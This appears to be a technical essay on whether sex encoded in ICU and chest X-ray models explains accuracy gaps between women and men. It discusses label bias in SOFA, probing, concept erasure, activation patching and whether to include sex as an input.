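*Sex differences in the SOFA score of ICU patients with sepsis* (Zimmermann, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,901 women and 3,177 men with sepsis in Swiss ICUs. On admission, the women's SOFA scores averaged 7.5 points and the men's 7.8. The difference came from the kidney, liver and clotting parts of the score, which all use laboratory cut-offs. Yet similar proportions of women and men died in the ICU (14% and 15%), as one would expect if the score understated how ill the women were.

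Other results fit that explanation less well. If SOFA seriously understated women's illness, women should die more often than men with the same score. After accounting for age and SOFA, Zimmermann and colleagues found that sex made only a small difference to the risk of death, with no sign that the score's relationship with death differed between the sexes. Among patients under 52, where the SOFA difference was a full point, 5.9% of the women and 8.1% of the men died. That could mean the younger women were less ill, though 40 deaths are too few to be sure.

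*Association of Sex Differences with Mortality and Organ Dysfunction*, a single-centre study of sepsis patients, also found higher creatinine in men. The men produced less urine per kilogram of body weight as well, which muscle mass doesn't readily explain. So some of the difference in kidney scores probably reflects a real difference in kidney function.

A difference of 0.3 points is also small compared with the typical error of 1.69 points in Liao and Voldman's SOFA forecasts. The cut-offs matter more for individual patients near one of them, especially because a rise of two points is enough to meet the usual definition of sepsis.

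#### The 2025 revision

SOFA-2, the first update of the score in about 30 years, doesn't appear to solve the problem. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared new thresholds proposed by a panel of 60 experts with the values that best separated patients by their risk of dying in the ICU, then tested the final score on data from 3.34 million ICU patients. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, a clinical guide to the changes by Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), lists new kidney cut-offs and points for dialysis, but no separate cut-offs for women and men.

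The new score changes the labels that models learn from. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* applied the old and new scores to MIMIC-IV, eICU and a database from Amsterdam. Of the 33,701 patients who had sepsis by both scores, 23% met the definition earlier under SOFA-2 and 16% met it later. Among patients who had sepsis only by the new score, the kidney component accounted for 32% to 57% of the disagreement, depending on the database. Recalculating the labels could therefore change a model's subgroup gap even if its predictions stay the same.

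A hospital can check whether a label understates illness in one sex by taking women and men with the same score and comparing their rates of an outcome that doesn't depend on the label's cut-offs, such as death within 30 days.

### Different care and different records

Treatment affects both the measurements in the record and the outcome. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, and a treatment missing from the model's inputs would cut their risk of death from 20% to 10%. If staff give it to 60% of the men and 40% of the women, 14% of the men and 16% of the women will die. If 57% of the group are men, a model that can't distinguish the sexes will predict about 15% for everybody. That is slightly too high for the men and slightly too low for the women, even though the measurements and the model's arithmetic are correct.

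Such differences in care seem to be common in medicine. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 studies published between 2018 and 2023. Of the 38 that analysed past patients' records, 33 found a statistically significant difference between women and men. Women were usually less likely to have invasive treatment. In one heart study, women's odds of having a narrowed artery opened were 31% lower than men's after adjustment for other factors. In a Swedish study, women with heart attacks waited longer for an ECG than men.

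Some differences went the other way. Women with dementia were more likely than men with dementia to receive medication, and rescuers were less likely to stop resuscitating a woman in cardiac arrest than a man.

The figure of 33 out of 38 studies probably overstates how common such differences are, because Veenhuizen and O'Malley searched for terms such as "gender bias" and "sex disparities", which researchers are more likely to use when they have found a difference. Nine of the 38 studies also did not adjust for several factors at once. Veenhuizen and O'Malley say they cannot tell whether the differences are unfair or reflect medical need and patients' choices. They also list no studies under intensive care, and 15 of the 41 are about the heart and circulation.

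Zimmermann and colleagues found modest differences between the treatment of women and men in intensive care. Of the men with sepsis, 23% received more than one drug to support the circulation, compared with 20% of the women, and 39% had a procedure in the ICU, compared with 35%. Men had slightly higher SOFA scores, so they may have needed more treatment. Similar shares of women and men received mechanical ventilation, and similar shares had limits placed on their treatment. Those limits matter for mortality models because a decision to stop treatment often determines whether and when a patient dies.

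#### When care becomes part of the label

Some labels depend directly on the care a patient receives. The circulation part of the original SOFA score uses drug doses, so a patient whose doctor prescribes more of a drug gets more points. In the Swiss registry, an untested organ gets no points. If staff order fewer blood tests for women, women's scores will be lower for the same degree of illness.

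A missed diagnosis also leaves a wrong label in the data. Suppose a woman has sepsis, nobody recognises it, and the model raises an alarm. The evaluation will count that alarm as false. If many women in the training data have the same wrong label, the model will also learn to give patients like them a lower risk, and the evaluation will count the lack of an alarm as correct.

Clinicians can check whether the recorded diagnoses contribute to the gap by reviewing a random sample of charts without knowing the patient's sex, the original diagnosis or the model's prediction. If the gap shrinks when the reviewers' diagnoses replace the recorded ones, the labels caused part of it. An easier first step is to compare the gap across prediction targets. A model with a large gap for sepsis and none for death may have a labelling problem, since recording a death doesn't require a diagnosis, although death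 still reflects the treatment the patient received.

### Patients who are harder to rank

AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. Imagine a model that gives every patient exactly the right risk, which is as good as any model can be. There are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and each patient has one of three levels of risk:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 2% risk | 450 | 700 |
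| Patients with a 10% risk | 450 | 150 |
| Patients with a 50% risk | 100 | 150 |
| Expected deaths | 104 | 104 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The AUROC is 0.06 higher for men, even though the death rates are equal and the risks are correct for everyone. More of the men have a very low or very high risk, which makes it easy to tell who is likelier to die. More of the women have a risk in between, and the model cannot rank two patients who both have a 10% risk. This gap is larger than any clear AUROC gap between women and men in the ICU studies above.

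Something like this could happen if many of an ICU's male patients were at low risk, recovering from planned heart surgery, while its female patients had more varied emergencies. Differences in case mix may also partly explain the link that Meng and colleagues found between death rates and AUROCs, although the earlier example shows that they can produce a gap even when death rates are the same.

To test the effect of case mix, researchers can give some patients in the test set more weight, so that the women and men have the same mix of ages, diagnoses and reasons for admission. If the weighted AUROCs for women and men are about equal, case mix explains the gap.

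Matching patients on the model's own risk scores instead would be a mistake, because it would hide a real fault in a model that uses women's records badly. Such a model may give most women scores near the average, which look just like the scores of women with similar risks.

### A different random seed

A random seed is the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training, so training again with a different seed gives a slightly different model.

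*Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of this in hospital data. The researchers trained 200 LSTMs to predict death in MIMIC-III, with sex among the inputs, and changed only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate overall, with a mean AUROC of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003. For some patients, though, the highest and lowest predicted risks differed by more than 50 percentage points.

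Dusenberry and colleagues then scored each network separately on 2,548 women and 3,089 men. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies. Networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because all 200 networks had nearly the same overall score, so one that did unusually well for men had to do a little worse for women.

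Changing the seed probably had a small effect on the gap. The overall score on these patients averaged 0.450, with a standard deviation of 0.0025. If that score is roughly the average of the women's and men's scores, and the two vary equally, a correlation of −0.44 implies that the gap between them had a standard deviation of about 0.008. A new seed would then rarely move the gap by more than 0.016, which is far too little to explain a large difference in missed deaths but enough to create or hide a gap of 0.01.

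Predictions also varied slightly more from network to network for women than for men. Women in this dataset had a slightly higher death rate, and the variation was larger for patients who died, so case mix may explain this difference too.

Researchers can measure how much the gap depends on the random seed by retraining the model ten or more times and reporting the gap for each seed. If the model is more accurate for women with some seeds and for men with others, there is no consistent gap to explain. This variation matters even if a hospital will use only one network, because a developer who trains several and keeps the one with the best overall accuracy leaves the gap between women and men largely to chance.

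## Does the encoding of sex explain the gap?

No study appears to have shown that encoding sex explains the accuracy gap in an ICU model, or to have run the full test. Encoding sex in the hidden state can shift every woman's risk score up or down, which changes how many deaths the alarm misses and how many false alarms it raises. But it can't easily make the model worse at ranking women by risk. Most of the direct evidence comes from chest X-ray models, which encode sex very strongly but seem to use it little. Their false alarm rates differ between women and men far more often than their AUROC does.

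### Shifts and noise

Suppose a model's risk scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The scores average 0 for men who survive and 1.5 for men who die, so the AUROC for men is $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.86. An alarm sounds for any score above 1, so it flags 69% of the men who die.

Suppose the same alarm catches only 50% of the women who die. The model might separate women who die from women who survive less well than it does for men, with survivors averaging 0 and those who die only 1.0. Or it might separate them as well as it does for men but score every woman 0.5 lower, so that survivors average −0.5 and those who die average 1.0.

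| | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.86 | 69% | 16% |
| Women, weaker separation | 0.76 | 50% | 16% |
| Women, scores shifted down | 0.86 | 50% | 7% |

Counting only missed deaths would not distinguish these cases. A single AUROC for all patients would not reveal the shift either, because with equal numbers of women and men it would fall only from 0.86 to 0.85.

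Weaker separation can occur without any encoding of sex. Adding random noise with a spread of about 1.1 to well-separated scores also lowers the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. Such noise could come from less frequent blood tests in women, even if the readout ignores sex.

A shift is what a trace of sex can produce. Let $s$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let $r$ be the part of the score that comes from everything else:

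$$\text{score} = r + a\,s$$

If $a$ is −0.5, every woman loses the same half point, and the AUROC among women stays the same.

Real models encode sex less cleanly. The probe on Liao and Voldman's LSTM had an AUROC of 0.83, which corresponds to a distance between the average woman and the average man of about 1.35 times the spread within each sex. To lower women's scores by 0.5 on average, the readout's weight on this blurred trace would have to be about −0.37, which would also add noise to everyone's score. If that noise is unrelated to the rest of the score, the prediction model's AUROC falls to 0.84 in both sexes, so it still ranks women as accurately as men.

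A trace of sex could still contribute to the accuracy gap in two ways. It could be noisier in one sex than in the other. More plausibly, the weight the network gives a later creatinine result could depend on an early trace of sex. That would change how the network ranks patients within each sex, and could make its ranking of women better or worse.

#### When a shift is correct

A shift is not necessarily a mistake. If 12% of both women and men die, a score of exactly 1 in the example corresponds to a 17% risk of death for a man and 30% for a woman, so the shift makes her risk look lower than it is. But if 6% of women and 12% of men die, a woman with that score has a risk of about 16%, close to the man's. Even then, the alarm would catch 69% of the men who die and 50% of the women who die.

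A shift can also occur because the model uses sex too little. For example, a network that scores a given creatinine result the same for both sexes may give women scores that are too low. Making better use of sex would then shrink the gap.

The ICU results only partly fit this scheme. The October LSTM in *Beyond Demographic Balance* shows a shift, with more alarms for men both among patients who died and among those who survived, but it receives sex as an input. The older LSTM of Röösli and colleagues does not receive sex. After it was retrained at Stanford, it underestimated risk more for women than for men, which a shift could explain, but it also ranked risk more accurately among women, which a simple shift cannot explain.

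### Comparing the sex direction with the readout

Without running the model again, a researcher can partly check whether its last prediction uses the trace of sex. Let $\delta$ be the average hidden state of women minus the average hidden state of men. With readout weights $w$,

$$\text{average score of women} - \text{average score of men} = w \cdot \delta$$

If $w \cdot \delta$ is zero, the readout gives women and men the same average score, however well a probe predicts sex.

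A probe's weights $v$ do not point along $\delta$, so calculating the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $v$ instead can be badly misleading. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, each with a spread of 1, that have a correlation of 0.8 within each sex. If women average 1 point higher than men on the first number and the same on the second, then $\delta = (1, 0)$. But the best linear probe has weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, because subtracting some of the second number cancels noise in the first.

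With readout weights of $(0.8, 1)$, women's scores are 0.8 points higher on average ($w \cdot \delta = 0.8$) even though the cosine is exactly zero, so a zero cosine does not show that the model makes no use of sex. With readout weights of $(0, 1)$, the average scores are equal even though the cosine is −0.62.

The value of $w \cdot \delta$ also has a weakness, because $\delta$ contains every average difference between the women and the men in the data. If more of the men than of the women are recovering from heart surgery, part of $\delta$ describes heart surgery. Calculating $\delta$ from women and men with the same diagnosis, age and ward removes some of these other differences. The comparison also covers only the last hour, but a trace of sex on the first day may have altered everything the network stored afterwards.

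### Erasing sex and measuring again

A more direct test removes the trace and runs the rest of the model as before. Language researchers call this amnesic probing, since the model has to predict as if it had forgotten the attribute. The simplest version deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weights:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

In the example with two numbers, deleting the probe's direction only lowers the AUROC for sex from 0.88 to 0.63, because the averages for women and men still differ. With readout weights of $(0.8, 1)$, women's scores remain 0.8 points higher than men's. Iterative nullspace projection removes the remaining linear information about sex by fitting a new probe, deleting its direction and repeating until no linear probe predicts sex better than chance. Each round also deletes some information unrelated to sex.

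Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does the job in one step, with the smallest average change to the hidden state that will work. For an attribute with two values it comes down to

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot (h - \mu)}{v \cdot \delta}\,\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state of all patients and $v$ holds the weights of a least-squares linear probe. The formula estimates sex along $v$ but makes the correction along $\delta$. Afterwards women and men have the same average hidden state, and no linear classifier can recover sex from the data used to fit the formula. In the example, the difference of 0.8 points disappears.

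The researcher then measures sensitivity, false-positive rate, AUROC and calibration again in each sex, with the original readout and threshold. The readout is kept frozen because one retrained on the erased states may use other information in place of the trace. Unchanged accuracy would then show that the model can predict as well without the trace, even though the original readout may have relied on it.

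Linear erasure also leaves information about sex that a nonlinear model can recover. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, applied LEACE to the internal states of chest X-ray models. For one called RAD-DINO, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 with a linear probe, but only to 0.994 with a multilayer probe. A linear readout can make little use of the remaining information, but the later steps of a recurrent network are nonlinear and might use it.

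If a researcher erases sex from an ICU model's hidden state at hour 10, the network can infer it again at hour 11 from new measurements such as weight or haemoglobin, so the erasure has to be repeated every hour. This may produce hidden states unlike any in training, which alone could make predictions worse. Deleting random directions that account for the same amount of variation gives a fair comparison.

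Erasing sex also removes information about heart surgery to the extent that the two are correlated, so a change in predictions does not prove that the model was using sex itself. $w \cdot \delta$ has the same problem.

### Putting in the other sex

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the matching part from another run. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used it on an open language model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. When they asked the model to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the patients it made up were women. They then recorded the model's internal state as it processed a sentence saying that the patient was male, and inserted that state while the model wrote new descriptions. The patch had little effect at normal strength, but at double strength all the patients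 described were men.

To test whether gender affects a clinical judgement, they took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words and patched in either "female" or "male". The model classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with "female" than with "male", though the figure varied with the wording of the question. Stating the gender in the prompt instead made a difference of 3.6 points. In a separate test on one patient with a worsening cough, the patch moved the correct diagnosis by an average of about a quarter of a place in the model's ranked list.

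These results are good evidence that the model uses gender. They are weak evidence about accuracy gaps, because nobody knew which of the anxious patients would become depressed, and the diagnostic test covered only one case. A patch at double strength may also have a larger effect than the faint traces of gender in an ordinary record.

The equivalent for an ICU model would be to subtract $\delta$ from a woman's hidden state. At the last hour this changes her score by $-w \cdot \delta$, which can already be calculated from the readout weights and $\delta$. Patching gives new information only at an earlier hour, because the network then carries the altered state forward and any effect of sex on how it handles later measurements can appear.

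Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that makes the output masculine could stand for "doctor" or for "man", and the training text gives no way to tell which. They also warn that changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours, and that the same change may work on some inputs and fail on others. For an ICU model, the useful cases are patients who break the usual pattern, such as women recovering from heart surgery.

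### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Sex can become a shortcut if one sex is ill much more often in the training data than among the patients the model will be used for.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) shows this under extreme conditions in a small imaging experiment. The researchers trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries in photoacoustic images of the calf. These images record the ultrasound that tissue gives off when it absorbs pulses of light. Every training set had 24 women and 24 men, and half of the 48 people were ill. The researchers changed only how many of the ill people were women. In the most unequal version, all the ill people were men and all the healthy people were women.

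Networks trained on that version had an AUROC 0.21 lower on a balanced group than on test patients with the same imbalance as the training data. Part of this difference arises because the imbalance inflated the higher score, since a network that detected only sex would also have scored very well on the imbalanced patients. The gap in missed diagnoses between women and men also tended to grow with the imbalance in training. In the network's internal states, the distance between women and men rose from 2.1 to 6.2, while the distance between ill and healthy people barely changed (4.1 and 3.8). The network seems to have encoded sex more strongly when sex helped predict illness.

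The study had only 147 participants, 40 of them in the test pool, and its margins of error were wide. The imbalance was also far greater than any in the ICU data. In Knopp and colleagues' most unequal training set, sex alone would predict illness with an AUROC of 1. At Stanford, where women had the higher death rate, sex alone would reach about 0.53 if women made up 45% of stays. In Boston, where the rates were almost equal, it would reach just over 0.50. Using sex as a proxy for the death rate would therefore improve a mortality model's predictions very little, although using it to interpret a blood test could still help.

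### The debate over chest X-rays

Two large studies of chest X-rays are often set against each other. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argued that a successful probe does not show use. They compare it to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false positives. (That is generous to linear probes, which can miss a trace stored in a nonlinear form.)

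They also trained a second version of each network to predict sex and race alongside disease, which rewards the network for encoding both. Comparing the two versions comes close to testing the effect of encoding directly. They set one threshold per network so that the overall false-positive rate was 20%. In each cell of the table, the figure for women comes first.

| X-rays and task | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, also trained on sex and race | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, also trained on sex and race |
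|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no disease | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 20% / 20% | 23% / 18% |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 20% / 20% | 18% / 21% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no disease | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 21% / 19% | 20% / 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 18% / 22% | 20% / 20% |

CheXpert contains X-rays from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC. Rewarding the networks for encoding sex and race changed the AUROC for either sex by at most 0.01, but it changed false-positive rates by up to 3 points, opening a gap on CheXpert and closing one on MIMIC-CXR. This matches the worked example of a trace that shifts scores. The evidence is thin because each column describes one network per dataset, and retraining with a different random seed might also have changed the rates a little.

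When Glocker and colleagues tested the CheXpert network on MIMIC-CXR, its false-positive rates for fluid were 19% for women and 21% for men, close to the 18% and 22% of the network trained on MIMIC-CXR. Two networks trained on different data are unlikely to have learned the same bias by chance, so the difference between women and men probably comes largely from which patients were in the test set.

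In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.59 between the encoding of sex and the gap in missed cases of collapsed lung, and 0.82 between the encoding of age and the gap in patients wrongly declared healthy.

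The reported p-value for sex implies that the correlation was based on about 24 networks, so the true correlation could be between roughly 0.25 and 0.80. A correlation across networks also can't show whether the encoding causes the gap or the gap causes the encoding, and some training choices might separately strengthen the encoding and widen the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. But they also found that networks trained to hide demographic information had the smallest average gaps across sex, age and race at other hospitals. This result is harder to attribute to coincidence, although such training changes more than the encoding.

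The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they emphasise different measures. Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, and a model's encoding of sex can shift those rates. Glocker and colleagues emphasise that AUROC was similar across groups. Yang and colleagues also found that, among networks that identify healthy patients, those with smaller error-rate gaps between women and men tended to have larger calibration gaps, with a correlation of −0.73. This trade-off fits the example of women who die half as often.

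Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that the X-ray model CheXzero missed disease more often in women than in men. They also predicted sex from the model's internal states using a linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.92. They suggest that this encoding could explain the missed disease, but they did not test that explanation, and a model could have both strong encoding and an accuracy gap even if the two were unrelated.

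### Evidence from 2026

The closest thing to a full test also used chest X-rays. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR to measure how well six frozen networks encoded 24 patient characteristics. They then removed each characteristic with a linear method, retrained the final classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell for ten X-ray findings.

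| Characteristic | Probe AUROC | Fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or white | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex more strongly than any other characteristic, but removing it barely changed their performance. Performance fell more when the removed characteristic was more closely associated with the finding. The odds ratio between the two explained about half of the variation in these falls, and after the researchers adjusted for it, the strength of encoding explained less than 1% more.

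If ICU models behave the same way, they should depend on sex more where death rates differ between the sexes. The log odds ratio between sex and death is about 0.04 for Röösli and colleagues' Boston patients and 0.26 for their Stanford patients, compared with an average of 0.09 between sex and the X-ray findings.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age as characteristics narrowed the gap between women and men. Overall AUROC fell by 0.026, and the gaps by sex and age did not narrow on average. The team didn't repeat the measurement after removing sex. They did repeat it after removing race, and the race gap went from 0.071 to 0.070.

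That null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap was in AUROC, which doesn't change if every risk score within one sex shifts by the same amount, so removing the trace of sex could have changed the error rates without changing the gap. If the original classifier made some use of sex, retraining it could also have hidden that. After linear removal, a multilayer probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so Kim and colleagues limit their claim to linear use. They also tried nonlinear erasure on five characteristics, and erasing sex and race again had the smallest effects.

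In a November study, Askari and Golnari measured error rates before and after linear erasure. They removed sex, race and age together, then trained new classifiers. For one model, the rate of ill patients wrongly classified as healthy was 16.7 points higher among people under 40 than in the reference age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher afterwards. So linear erasure can shrink a gap in error rates between groups. The difference between women and men was near zero both before and after, so there was no sex gap to explain.

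Their main finding concerns privacy. They tested whether an attacker could work out that a patient's X-rays had been in the training data, and whether this was easier for patients whose sex, race or age the model encoded more strongly. On CheXpert, all 72 associations they tested were close enough to zero to count as none. This doesn't show whether encoding sex affects accuracy, because a model can protect everyone's privacy equally and still miss more disease in one sex.

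#### Ranking or threshold?

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on the type of gap. They fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers to the outputs of nine frozen networks, gave each classifier a single threshold, and compared women and men within each of five datasets. Not every dataset had labels for every finding. The table shows how many classifiers had a statistically significant difference between the sexes.

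| Dataset | Classifiers tested | Difference in AUROC | Difference in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the eight differences in AUROC were for an enlarged heart in the Spanish dataset PadChest, where AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. On MIMIC-CXR, the sex with the lower false positive rate also had lower sensitivity in 102 of the 117 classifiers, compared with about 59 expected by chance. This pattern indicates that one sex's scores were shifted lower relative to the decision threshold.

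An AUROC difference is harder to detect than a difference in false positives, so the zeros do not rule out real gaps in ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often the test detects an AUROC gap by assigning race labels to patients at random and adding noise to the scores of the smallest group. Noise with half the spread of the scores produced a typical gap of 0.042, which the test detected 25% of the time. Twice as much noise produced a gap of 0.078, which the test detected 64% of the time. Women and men form larger groups, so the test would detect gaps of these sizes between them more often.

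The study doesn't show that the encoding of sex caused the shifts. Its results for race are a reason for caution, because classifiers built on a network with random weights had differences in false positives about as large as those of classifiers built on trained networks. A group's scores can therefore end up higher or lower even if the network has learned nothing about that group.

### A test on hospital records

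One study comes closer to intensive care, though its model was given each patient's sex. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), researchers trained a language model on emergency records from MIMIC-IV to predict triage scores, which set how urgently staff should see each patient. Men's average predicted score was 0.033 lower than women's. After the researchers removed the sex field, replaced gendered words in the notes and retrained the model, the difference shrank to 0.0005, with a 95% range of about 0.013 in either direction.

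The remaining records probably still contained clues to sex, but the model did not use them to reproduce the difference in scores. This suggests that, at least in triage, an explicit label can shift scores when weaker clues do not. But this comparison uses average scores, not errors. If women and men differed in how urgently they needed care, equal average scores would be less accurate.

### The missing experiment

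No study appears to have measured encoding, use and the subgroup gap in one recurrent ICU model, or in any other model that reads a patient's record over time. Liao and Voldman measured encoding. Röösli and colleagues measured gaps in a different LSTM. The missing experiment would combine them and add the test of use:

1. Train an LSTM to predict death without sex among its inputs, using at least ten random seeds, and choose one alarm threshold for each network.
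2. Probe each network for sex with a linear and a multilayer probe, and do the same with an untrained copy.
3. Measure AUROC, sensitivity, false-positive rate and calibration in women and men.
4. Erase sex at the last hour, then at every hour, with the network, readout and threshold frozen, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Do the same with random directions, and with severe liver disease, which the network ought to be using.

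Step 5 tests the method with two controls. Erasing random directions should change little, and erasing the encoding of liver disease should reduce accuracy. If neither happens as expected, a null result for sex is uninformative.

A stronger check is to train another network on data altered to make sex a shortcut for predicting death. The researcher removes from the training data about half of the women who died, so that women die about half as often as men in it. A network that can infer sex can then reduce its training error by giving women lower scores. On a complete set of test patients, it should miss more of the women who die, and erasing sex should help it identify some of them. If erasure doesn't help here, where the cause is known, it can't show whether the encoding of sex explains the gap in the ordinary network.

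The experiment could also vary how strongly the model encodes sex. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* defines such a test, which measures the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how they score on fairness measures, and applies it to chest X-rays and skin conditions. For an ICU model, the researcher would add a second output that predicts sex, reward some networks for predicting it correctly and penalise others for doing so, and check whether the accuracy gap between women and men changes with the strength of the encoding.

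Assuming that the probes find sex and the network has a clear gap to begin with, the results of step 4 would mean roughly the following:

| Predictions after erasure | Gap after erasure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model encodes sex without using it in a linear form, and the gap has another cause |
| Changed | Smaller | The trace of sex, or something that goes with it, contributes to the gap |
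| Changed | Larger | The model was using the trace to correct for a real difference between the sexes |
| Changed | Unchanged | The model uses the trace, but the gap has another cause |

The data for this test already exist. The LSTM in *Beyond Demographic Balance* was trained on 17,883 stays, 2,152 of which ended in death. Its test set leaves a margin of about ±7 points on the sensitivity gap, but a change in the gap can be measured more precisely because the same patients appear before and after erasure. If erasure made the alarm catch 10 dying women it had missed and miss 2 it had caught, with the numbers reversed for men, the gap would move by 6.6 points, with a margin of about ±4.

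The harder requirement is a clear gap between women and men. If the gap could easily be zero, nobody can say what share of it the encoding of sex explains. The LSTM that Röösli and colleagues retrained at Stanford would be a sensible starting point, because it had no sex input and its calibration was worse for women.

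## Should sex be removed from the model or given to it openly?

In experiments so far, including the sex field has made little difference to an ICU model's overall accuracy. Removing traces of sex from the hidden state is much harder than deleting the field, and it can create gaps that the original model lacked if death rates differ between women and men. Including sex can correct risk estimates, but it can also make predictions worse for particular groups, such as older women. Developers can check for this by training one extra model. They can also correct some gaps after training by recalibrating the risks or setting a different alarm threshold for each sex.

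### The case for removal

One reason to remove sex is to keep a model from relying on it unnoticed. If doctors have missed sepsis more often in women, a network that can infer sex may learn from those wrong labels to predict a lower risk for every woman. It couldn't do this if its inputs contained no trace of sex. In the triage study described above, the difference in average scores between women and men almost vanished after the researchers removed the sex field and the gendered words.

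One argument against removing sex is that the wrong labels stay in place. If a symptom is common in women whose sepsis went unrecognised, the network will still learn that the symptom is fairly harmless. Removal also stops the network from using sex to correct for a real difference between women and men. The chest X-ray experiments suggest that the trace of sex in the model may not have affected the predictions anyway.

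The other reason to remove sex is that the model's hidden states can leak it. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* describes hospital software that passes a model's hidden states to a separate system for search or monitoring. The people who run that system may have permission to see the hidden states but not the patient's record, and a probe would let them recover a field that the hospital meant to withhold. This matters much less inside an ICU, because staff who can see the risk score can usually see the sex field too. Privacy is therefore a good reason for removal only if the hidden states leave the system that holds the record.

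### The case for inclusion

The main reason to include sex is that the same measurements can indicate different risks in women and men. Suppose that, among patients with the same creatinine value, 200 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men die. A model trained on these patients with creatinine as its only input would predict the overall death rate of 15% for everyone, which is too low for the women (20%) and too high for the men (10%).

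| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 10% |
| Predicted without any information about sex | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted when other measurements make the correct sex 75% likely | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Predicted with the sex field | 20% | 10% |

If the alarm threshold is 18%, the model without sex flags none of these women. If the threshold is 12%, it flags all of them, but also all 1,000 men. The third row is closest to an ordinary ICU network, which can partly infer sex from body size or blood tests. Erasing the inferred information about sex would move the network's predictions back to 15%, further from the truth for both sexes.

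Real differences are probably much smaller than this. Zimmermann and colleagues found that sex had little effect on the risk of death in sepsis after they accounted for age and SOFA score. *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes*, a nationwide cohort study, raises the possibility of a larger effect for SAPS 3, a score of how ill patients are on admission. SAPS 3 includes creatinine but is not calibrated separately for women and men, so a woman may be more ill than a man with the same score. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and say no study had examined it for SAPS 3.

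One objection to including sex is that the difference may come from care rather than biology. Suppose the women's risk is 20% because staff start their treatment later. The forecast is still correct, and an alarm that prompts earlier treatment would help them. But if doctors use the forecast to decide whether further treatment is worthwhile, the delay would harm women twice, first by raising their risk and then by making doctors less likely to continue treatment. The forecast would also be too high once the hospital fixed the delay.

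### Training a network to hide sex

The projection methods described in the previous section erase sex from a finished network. Adversarial training tries to keep it out from the start. The developers attach a small classifier that predicts sex from the hidden state, and train it together with the network:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{sex}}(\theta, \phi), \qquad \min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{sex}}(\theta, \phi)$$

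Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the clinical task and $L_{\text{sex}}$ is the classifier's error. Training adjusts the classifier's weights $\phi$ to predict sex better, and the network's weights $\theta$ to improve the clinical prediction while making sex harder to predict. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the network's two goals. Gradient reversal does this by calculating how each network weight would have to change to help the classifier, then reversing the sign.

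After training, the developers discard the classifier, freeze the network and fit a new probe. They do this because a new probe may be able to predict sex from the hidden states even if the original classifier could not.

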